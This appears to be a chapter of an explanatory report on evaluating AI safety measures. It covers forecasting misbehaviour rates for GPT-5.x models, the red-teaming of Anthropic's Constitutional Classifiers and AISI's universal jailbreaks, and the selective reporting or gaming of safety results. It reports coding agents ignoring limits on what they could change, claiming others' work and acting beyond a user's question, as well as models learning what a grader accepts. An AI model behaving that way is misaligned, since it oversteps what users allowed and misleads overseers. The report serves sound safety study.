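Before release, a developer can check its environment by having the old model answer its own past conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the old model's real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them.

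### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts changed

OpenAI published its first forecasts for 11 categories in the GPT-5.4 card, dated 5 March 2026. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than these model-only forecasts, but in ten of the 11 categories they were higher. The forecast for sexual content was 47 per 100,000, and the real rate was 110. (OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 also differ between the card and the later paper, so the measurements may not match exactly.)

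Williams and colleagues filed their preregistration on 6 March. It fixed the 20 categories, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. They say they filed it before the release, but the window opened on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy, which hardly matters because they filed before the window opened.

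After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic. On 20 April it filed new forecasts and left everything else in the plan unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The new forecasts were closer to the real rates in eight of the 11 categories from the March card, and the forecast for sexual content rose to 92.

The team hadn't seen the outcomes when it made these forecasts, so it could not have adjusted them to fit. But it made them more than six weeks after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model. They are evidence of how well the improved method works, while the March forecasts are better evidence of what OpenAI could predict at the time.

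After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts wrongly, and correcting them made that method more accurate. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

| Version | Better than "no change" | *p* | Better than Challenging Prompts | *p* |
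|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

With nine categories there are 512 ways to reverse the signs, and 24 of them gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the corrected result. The p-value is therefore 24/512, or 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Williams and colleagues rightly say that nobody should call the result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones from around the time of release, did not pass either test.

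The history is also a good argument for preregistration. Without the dated plans, readers would have seen only the last row of the table and could not have known how much the result depended on the version. A developer can avoid copying errors by registering its forecasts together with the code and data that produce them.

OpenAI has not managed to complete the fifth step for every model. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy. By June, when GPT-5.6 was ready, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with production. It forecast 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, but found no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 must therefore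 come from the change in measurement.

A developer that improves its simulation should keep a working copy of the old version until it has checked the old forecasts. If it can't, it can make new forecasts before anyone looks at the outcomes, as the GPT-5.4 team did.

### Searching for misbehaviour that nobody expected

A safety measure can reduce one kind of harm and introduce another. For example, a model that learns to refuse more politely might also begin to claim that it has reported a user to the police. The developer will not have a grader for a behaviour it did not anticipate, so the third step is an open-ended search.

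The main evidence that this search can work comes from calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that model and found the behaviour. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew existed.

For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 turns. They derived the threshold in three steps:

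- They assumed that the audit would always notice a new behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. This is an assumption of perfect recall above ten cases.
- They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each.
- A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In about 700,000 turns, 20 cases is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000.

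The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, as predicted. How reassuring this is depends on the first assumption, about how many cases the audit needs to detect a pattern. If it needed 50, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 10 per 100,000. Even a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would mean 29,000 cases a day in a product with a billion daily responses.

OpenAI has tested how well a different monitor, used for coding agents, recognises unfamiliar behaviour. This monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. To imitate a behaviour that nobody had foreseen, OpenAI removed the description of a behaviour from the monitor's instructions. Of the cases that had previously scored 3, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half scored 3 again. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they might not have seen the rest. An audit with similar weaknesses would fall well short of perfect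 recall.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

Gains are easier to predict for chat, because a response usually depends on little except the conversation. But a coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one task, to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and each result affects what it does next. The developer can rarely rebuild every outside system as it was at the time. It also can't give an untested model access to the live systems, because the model might delete data that the developer wants to protect.

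Williams and colleagues let a second language model make up the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical call could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed nothing from outside;
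- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other tasks;
- access to network services that let it read data but not change anything.

To test whether the simulated results were realistic, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the end of a task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was made with all four kinds of help.

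GPT-5.4 also powered the simulator, so another model or a human engineer might have noticed differences that it missed. Realistic-looking records could still have the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI checked this by having GPT-5.4 repeat its own past tasks with simulated tools, and found rates of misalignment that agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars".

OpenAI then used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 to compare it with GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more in several categories, almost always in minor ways. The model sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or began making changes when the user had only asked a question. Misbehavior at the second-highest severity level occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none occurred at the highest level.

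When a developer tests a safety measure this way, the simulator may be least accurate in the cases where the measure has an effect. The record of the original task helps less when the new agent acts differently, and a safety measure often works by changing what the agent does. If an agent now asks for permission before it deletes files, the simulator has to generate everything that follows without the record's help.

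### Comparing the same conversations with and without the measure

OpenAI's forecasts compare whole models, but a developer can use the same method to isolate one safety measure. In paired regeneration, the developer takes a random sample of conversation openings and generates one response to each with the measure and one without, keeping everything else the same. The grader should not know which responses were generated with the measure.

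Suppose a developer has given its model new training against harassment and tests it on 400,000 openings. Without the training, 240 responses are harmful (60 per 100,000), and with it, 180 are (45 per 100,000). The developer should also report how the pairs divide:

| | Harmful with training | Acceptable with training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful without training | 150 | 90 |
| Acceptable without training | 30 | 399,730 |

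The training prevented 90 harmful responses and introduced 30, for a net gain of 60. If it had no effect, each of the 120 pairs that differ would be equally likely to show a harmful response prevented or introduced, and chance would almost never produce a split of 90 to 30. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 16% to 34%, which is good evidence of a gain but not of a gain of at least 25%. People can read all 120 pairs in a day or so, and the 30 new failures may show what the training got wrong.

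Part of the disagreement will be random, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. The developer can measure this part by generating two responses to the same message without the training and comparing them. With an output filter, the developer can remove the randomness by generating each response once and then applying the filter to it, so any difference must come from the filter.

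The "without" group should also be simulated, because comparing simulated responses with real ones from production can make a new model look safer than it is. In the forecasts for GPT-5.4, its simulated harassment rate was 36.5 per 100,000, 35% lower than GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But when GPT-5.2 answered the same past conversations in the simulation, its rate was 37.6, so GPT-5.4's was only 3% lower. Almost all of the apparent improvement came from the simulated environment. In production, the harassment rate rose by 13%.

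OpenAI now compares one simulation with another for this reason. In simulations based on GPT-5.5's past conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 40% more disallowed sexual responses than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health responses. These were the only significant differences. OpenAI used a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories. With ten categories, that threshold would produce about one false alarm on average even if the models were identical. The fall in disallowed mental-health responses is therefore too uncertain to advertise before release, but it is a reasonable prediction to check afterwards.

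The developer can turn a paired result into a forecast by multiplying the current production rate by the proportional change in the simulation. For harassment and GPT-5.4, this would have given 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54 per 100,000, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. But the adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

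Pairing removes an error only if the error affects both systems equally. If the simulated browser rarely gives a model the chance to misuse it, as may have happened with calculator hacking, both systems will appear safe and the comparison will miss most of the problem. The developer should therefore check that the system without the measure fails about as often in the simulation as it does in production.

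The developer can then register the forecast, release the measure to a random half of its users and compare the two groups. If the forecast was a 25% fall and the fall in the trial is 10%, either the simulation was inaccurate or users reacted to the measure in a way the simulation could not reproduce.

### What a single regenerated response leaves out

In a simulation, the user never replies to the new response. Paired regeneration therefore counts a refusal as a success even if the user would have rephrased the request and got an answer, so it tends to overstate how well a filter works against determined users.

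The simulation can also understate a gain, because the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model. Suppose the old model agreed to help write insults in its second reply, and the developer tests the new system on the user's tenth message. The new system has to continue a conversation that it might have stopped eight messages earlier. If it keeps helping, the simulation counts a failure that might never have happened in real use.

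Like a single-turn test, the simulation misses the effect of measures that work over a long conversation, such as reminders to take a break. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Those experiments forecast the overall rates for a new model, however, and the result could differ for a measure that changes how conversations develop. To test such a measure, the developer would need a simulated user that reacts to each answer, and evidence that this user behaves like real ones.

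Past conversations also cannot include the requests that people will make once they find a way around the new filter.

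## Safeguards against deliberate misuse

Some safeguards are meant to stop people who are trying to defeat them, such as someone who wants a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon. Most methods so far are based on counting harmful responses in ordinary use, which works poorly for these safeguards.

### Why ordinary traffic is weak evidence

Serious attempts at misuse are very rare. Suppose ten people a year seek help with a weapon and send 100 messages each, on a product that handles a trillion messages a year. A random sample of a million messages has about one chance in a thousand of including any of theirs. Sampling suspicious conversations would find more, but the most skilled attackers make their requests look harmless. If an attacker succeeds this way, the grader may also miss it, and the attacker has no reason to report it.

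Attackers also change their methods in response to the safeguard, so last month's results may not predict next month's. And the number of blocked attempts is as weak a measure as the number of banned accounts. In this invented example, a filter blocks 900 attempts in one month and 450 in the next:

| | Attempts | Blocked | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Second month, if half the attackers gave up | 500 | 450 | 50 |
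| Second month, if attackers found a way past the filter | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |

The developer sees only the blocked attempts, so it can't tell whether successful attacks halved or rose more than fivefold. It can regularly send known attacks through the live system to check that the filter still catches them, but this won't reveal new attacks.

The developer therefore needs evidence of both the safeguard's benefit and its burden on ordinary users. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to break the safeguard, can show the benefit. Real traffic contains plenty of harmless requests, so it can show the burden. Anthropic has published both kinds of evidence for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

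### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that check a main model's input and output. Both filters are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples, generated using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's input. The other scores the response as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

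The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so one lucky answer would help little.

Their evidence comes from three different systems:

| System | Evidence of protection | Effect on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product |
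|---|---|---|
| Prototype covering all four kinds of weapon | People attacked it for over 3,000 hours | Refused about 44% of traffic |
| Improved version covering the same weapons | Researchers replayed a sample of the attacks on the prototype | False-positive rate of about 1.74% |
| Improved version covering chemical weapons only | Researchers ran an automated test | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |

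The best-known result is from the automated test of the third system, in which 10,000 artificial attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not a typical attacker's success rate. The prompts were also fixed, so they were not revised after the filters blocked them.

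Human testers could adapt their attacks, but they attacked only the prototype. About 183 people took an active part, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports showed answers to all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. This result is less impressive because the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A developer that combined the prototype's test results with the third system's low refusal rate would wrongly imply that one system had achieved both.

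In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had gotten past all eight.

### "Not statistically significant" does not mean free

Sharma and colleagues measured how much the third system increased refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users. The rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to about 19 conversations. They also estimated, from token prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, that an efficient implementation of the filters would add 23.7% to the cost of computing responses.

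Anthropic describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a much larger increase. If the model refused 1% of conversations without the filters, the 95% interval for the rise would run from just below zero to about 0.8 percentage points. For a product with a million conversations a day, the best estimate would be 3,800 extra refusals daily, but 8,000 would also fit the data. If the largest acceptable rise were 0.5 points, the result would not be enough to show that the filters stay within that limit.

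The true increase in refusals is also probably above zero. Filters can only add to the model's own refusals, so the increase is zero only if they never block a response the model would have given.

The average also doesn't show which users the extra refusals affect. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and accounted for half of the extra refusals, the filters would block 19% of chemistry conversations. A chemistry teacher might find the product useless even if most users never noticed a change.

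### Shadow deployment

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor to these filters. Anthropic measured its effect on ordinary users through a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The procedure for such a system is as follows:

1. A user sends a request, and the model answers as usual.
2. A small classifier called a probe scores the exchange, using the model's internal activity. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced that activity.
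3. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange too. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores and records whether it would have refused. The user receives the answer either way.
5. The developer divides the number of recorded refusals by the number of requests. Anthropic's result, the flag rate, was 0.05%, or one request in 2,000.

This gives the developer a large sample of real requests without inconveniencing anyone. If the flag rate is too high, the developer can adjust the threshold before any user gets a refusal. But the developer can't see how users would react to refusals, for example whether a chemist would rephrase a blocked question or cancel a subscription.

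A shadow deployment also can't show how attackers would adapt, because the filter never blocks them and they get no feedback. Anthropic made a related point in June 2026 about separate safeguards that it had at first hidden from users of Claude Fable 5. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* defines the flag rate as the share of all queries that the system refuses, so it includes any real attempts to get help with a weapon as well as false alarms. But Anthropic's summary of the paper, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Most flags probably were false alarms, since real attempts are so rare, but the developer would have to read a random sample of the flagged exchanges to find out.

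### Comparing the two versions' refusals

The same summary calls 0.05% "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". That compares it with the earlier 0.38, but the two figures measure different things:

| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| What it measures | Rise in refusals compared with the unfiltered model | Share of traffic that the filters would refuse |
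| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The difference in units alone could reverse the comparison. If each conversation contained ten queries and no conversation had more than one flag, flagging 0.05% of queries would flag 0.5% of conversations.

A fairer comparison in the paper is with Anthropic's own implementation of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is about 32% lower. Two intermediate designs refused less than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The four rates may not cover the same period, because the paper describes a month of shadow deployment for the final system, but a caption attributes all four rates to the first week after deployment.

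The new system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the earlier design did. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

### Human attacks on the second version

In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, people tried to get the final system to answer eight forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $35,000. An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give, and an answer counted if it earned at least half that model's score. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight.

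The testers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. This is better evidence than Anthropic had in 2025 because the testers attacked the same system whose refusals Anthropic measured on real traffic.

There is weaker evidence that the new system is harder to break than the old one. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier design, or 0.019 per thousand, compared with 0.005 per thousand for the new one. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but testers learn from their failures. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the two campaigns.

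The rule of three cannot give an upper limit on risk when testers find no universal jailbreak, because it assumes random trials, whereas an attacker searches for a weakness and can reuse it once found. Participants in the reward programme for one of the intermediate designs also found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the programme then found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

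### Independent tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the effort required had grown. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Protection was often much weaker for other kinds of misuse, so a result for biology should not support a claim about misuse in general.

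AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated method found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. The method took experts months to develop, and AISI's accounts on OpenAI's service were exempt from bans. The finding is therefore strong evidence that a skilled and well-funded attacker can get past these safeguards, but weaker evidence that a novice can. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

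Outside testing can also improve a safeguard. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), led Anthropic to change the architecture of its classifiers. After such a change, the developer has to measure again how often the safeguard flags harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier it introduced for Claude Fable 5 flagged them more often during routine coding. CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong.

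### What the developer can claim

For the second version, the evidence supports a claim like this: "In our tests, paid attackers rarely got detailed help with weapons, and those who did needed many hours. On a month of real traffic, the filters would have refused about one request in 2,000." To claim that the filters increased the effort, the developer also needs to know how long the same attackers take to break the model without the filters.

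The evidence does not support any claim about how many attacks safeguards have prevented, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes no such claim. It judges the risk that the company's models help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", citing classifiers, reward programmes, searches for widely available jailbreaks and repairs of known ones.

Sharma and colleagues estimate how much harder the filters make it to build a weapon, using a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at each step with full help from an AI model and 50% with partial help. Their best tester got full help on 60% of questions, so they assume that an attacker facing the filters has a 77% chance at each step (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%). Under these assumptions, the chance of completing a 50-step process falls from 7.7%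 to about 0.0002%, a factor of roughly 36,000.

That factor depends almost entirely on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each step. With three independent tries per step, the chance of completing all 50 steps would fall only from 99% to 54%, a factor of 1.8. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and note that real non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking again.

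### Why the number of attackers dominates

Let *N* be the number of people who seriously try to misuse the system each year and *s* the share who eventually get the help they want. Let *q* be the chance that such help leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and *H* the harm from one attack. The expected harm per year is

*N* × *s* × *q* × *H*.

If a safeguard lowers *s* from *s*₀ to *s*₁ and changes nothing else, it prevents an expected harm of *N*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)*qH*. Suppose 80% of attackers would succeed without it. The table shows how many it would stop each year if 5% still succeeded, and if 20% did:

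| Serious attackers per year | Stopped if 5% still succeed | Stopped if 20% still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 60,000 |

If the attackers' success rate is 20% rather than 5%, the estimate of harm prevented changes by about a fifth. Uncertainty about the number of attackers changes that estimate by a factor of 10,000, and more red-teaming does not reduce this uncertainty. The success rate matters much more for the harm that remains, which is four times as high at 20% as at 5%.

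The developer also can't use the success rate per attempt as *s*. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 64% of attackers who try 20 times will succeed at least once. *N* may also change, since a safeguard might discourage some attackers or send them to another product.

A developer can still calculate how many attackers would make the safeguard worth its cost. Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day and the filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or about 1.8 million a year. If each refusal costs a user the equivalent of $1, the annual cost is $1.8 million, before computing costs. Let *H* be $1 billion and *q* one in 10,000, and suppose the filter lowers the attackers' success rate from 80% to 5%. It prevents an expected $75,000 of harm per attacker, so it is worth having if there are at least 25 serious attackers a year. If *q* is one in a million, the threshold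 rises to about 2,400.

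## Selective reporting and gaming

A thorough study of a safety measure produces more results than most readers want, such as rates for 20 behaviours in several groups of users over many weeks, perhaps from two graders. The developer therefore has to choose which results to publish. If it chooses after seeing them, it can make a useless safety measure look effective without stating anything false.

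Some reporting choices are misleading but honest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's testing of its o3 model. OpenAI used multiple-choice virology questions with one correct answer each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden an increase in potentially dangerous knowledge. But OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio only published its recommendation to use the harder one after OpenAI's report came out. When a choice is honest, the report usually states it, and the reason for it doesn't depend on the result.

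Selective reporting means measuring several things and publishing only the favourable results. The signs are categories missing since the last report or unexplained changes in method, with every such choice helping the developer's case.

Deliberate gaming means changing the system or the test to raise the score without improving safety. The published results may be complete, but the gain shrinks or disappears when someone repeats the evaluation with fresh prompts, a different grader or human readers.

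A reviewer can seldom prove what a developer intended, but doesn't need to. The developer has the burden of proof, so the reviewer can ask for the missing result and withhold credit until the developer provides it.

### Nine categories, two summaries

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rates of disallowed content in ChatGPT traffic changed as follows, according to Williams and colleagues:

| Category | GPT-5, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.1, per 100,000 turns | Difference | Relative change |
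|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | −15.5 | −44% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | −7.4 | −24% |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | −16.4 | −24% |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −2% |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | +3.6 | +47% |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | +38.4 | +120% |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | +26.6 | +233% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | +7.0 | +292% |
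| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | +1.9 | about 18-fold |

OpenAI published rates for all nine categories. The next summary is invented, to show what a less open developer could have done with the first four rows:

> GPT-5.1 is safer than GPT-5 in everyday use. Help with violent wrongdoing fell by 44%, help with non-violent wrongdoing by 24% and disallowed sexual content by 24%. Unsafe responses on self-harm also fell.

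Every figure in it is correct. Taken together, the four categories fell from 141 to 102 per 100,000 turns, or 28%. Here is a summary of the whole table:

Three of nine categories fell by 24% to 44%, self-harm barely changed, and five rose. Harassment more than doubled, hate more than tripled, and sexual content involving minors almost quadrupled. The total across all nine rose 20%, from 195 to 233 per 100,000 turns.

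The total is crude because it gives every category the same weight and may count one response twice, but it is enough to refute "safer in everyday use" as a general claim.

Neither summary mentions the simulation results. When both models answered GPT-5's past conversations, GPT-5.1 again gave more harassing responses (38.6 per 100,000 against 27.5) and more hateful ones (20.2 against 12.2), so the model itself probably caused part of those rises. It also gave slightly more disallowed sexual content (65.0 against 58.4). The fall in sexual content in production may therefore have come from a change in what users asked for, in which case the developer in the invented summary would be taking credit for that change.

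Even the full table is selective, because it includes only the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts also cover. That is a reasonable limit, but it excludes emotional reliance and all the deceptive behaviours.

### Choices that can create a gain

Leaving out categories is only one way to produce a gain. Each of these choices can also have an innocent explanation:

| Choice | How it can create a gain | What a reviewer might notice |
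|---|---|---|
| Time window | The developer reports only the best weeks | The dates match neither the launch nor the earlier report, and there are no weekly rates |
| Denominator | The developer drops failed runs or adds harmless traffic | The totals don't add up, or nobody counted the exclusions |
| Comparator | The developer compares the system with an unusually bad one | The system it replaced is missing |
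| Definition | The developer narrows what counts as harm | The category has the same name but new instructions |
| Grader | The developer switches to a more lenient one | No set of responses has labels from both graders |
| Relative figures | A large percentage stands for a handful of cases | There are no starting rates or counts |
| Training against the grader | The model learns what the grader accepts | Human readers find a smaller gain |

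Suppose the harassment rate averaged 60 per 100,000 turns before a launch, and was 48, 61, 66 and 45 in the four weeks after it. The average over those four weeks is 55, a fall of 8%. A developer that reports only the first week can claim a fall of 20%.

Excluding failed runs can distort a score, especially in tests of AI agents, where software often crashes or times out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score, and most dropped at least some failures without a visible count. In a hypothetical safety test of 1,000 conversations, a model gives 50 harmful responses. The developer then adds a filter that crashes on 100 long conversations, which had produced 20 of the harmful responses. If the developer drops the crashed runs, the harmful response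 rate falls from 5% to 3.3% (30 of 900), although no answer has become safer.

In the GPT-5 series, whether a model appears safer also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5.4 gave 63.4 harassing responses per 100,000 turns in production, 10% fewer than GPT-5.1 but 13% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and about twice as many as GPT-5.

Changing the definition of success can change a score more than most safety measures do. Masters and colleagues rescored the same saved results from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and the success rate was 34.2% or 13.3% depending on the definition. On τ-bench, which tests tool use, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

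*IatroBench* (2026) shows how a grader can miss a whole kind of harm. It tests whether models leave out medical information that a patient needs. A structured evaluation found some harm from omission in 551 responses, but a second grader, a language model with its own scoring guide, found none in 477 of them (87%). Doctors who used the second grader's guide mostly agreed with it, so much of the gap seems to come from the guide rather than from careless grading. A developer that switched from the first method to the second could report a large improvement without changing the model.

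Relative figures can mislead in either direction. The 18-fold rise in extremism amounts to 1.9 more responses per 100,000 turns, while the 44% fall in violent wrongdoing amounts to 15.5 fewer. Reporting only one of these changes would be selective, whether a critic cites the rise or a developer cites the fall.

Averages can hide a bad result too. *EvalCards* (2025) found that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had reported its safety as one average over six test datasets. Readers could not tell whether the model did badly on a particular problem, such as toxicity or bias.

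Training against the grader is the hardest of these practices to detect from published figures. Suppose a grader tends to pass any reply about suicide that includes a helpline number. A model trained against that grader may learn to add the number to every such reply, including those that also give dangerous advice. Its score would improve even on conversations not used in training, because the fault is in the grader. The developer should keep a separate grader, or a set of human labels, that never influences training.

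### Testing many outcomes

A developer can find a false gain without making any questionable choice, simply by looking in enough places. Suppose a safety measure does nothing, and the developer runs 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of showing a false gain. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then needs a *p*-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false gain falls back to just under 5%. However, testing at 0.0025 takes about 1.9 times as much data as testing at 0.05, by the earlier formula for sample size, so the harassment filter would need nearly 700,000 turns in each group instead of 366,000. A developer can avoid most of this increase by naming one main outcome in advance and labelling the rest as exploratory.

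Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real changes. The developer ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With nine tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Applied to the nine categories for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, with about 200,000 conversations from each model, the method gives roughly these results:

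| Category | Direction | *p*-value | Holm's limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Up | below 0.001 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| Hate | Up | below 0.001 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Violent wrongdoing | Down | 0.004 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | Up | 0.007 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Sexual content | Down | 0.04 | 0.010 | No |

The other four categories have *p*-values above 0.1. Only one of the four falls in the flattering summary remains significant, along with three rises. The fall in sexual content would have counted as significant in a report that covered only that category. The result for content involving minors is borderline and would not be significant under the Bonferroni correction. These calculations account only for chance and cannot show whether the model or its users caused a change.

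Readers can make such a correction only if they know how many tests the developer ran and how many systems it tried. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

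To measure how much such testing can raise a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap, which makes choosing the higher score unfair. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points too high by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality, but choosing the higher score still favours the luckier version.

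Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their count shows that Meta had the opportunity to select among them, but not how much it gained. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They accept that there can be good reasons for private testing, and recommend setting a public limit on the number of versions and permanently publishing every score.

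In the same study, researchers trained models on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount fixed. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. This uneven result should worry a reviewer, although training on realistic conversations is reasonable in itself.

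### What developers leave out of their reports

To show what a safeguard achieves, a developer has to publish results both with and without it. In July 2025 Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, reported that most companies published only one or the other. The study, from the research group FAR.AI, covers models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Developer and model | Published safety results at the time |
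|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | With and without safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Without, from "low-refusal" versions it did not clearly define |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | With safeguards only |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results with safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A general statement that it had found no meaningful help to attackers |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None |

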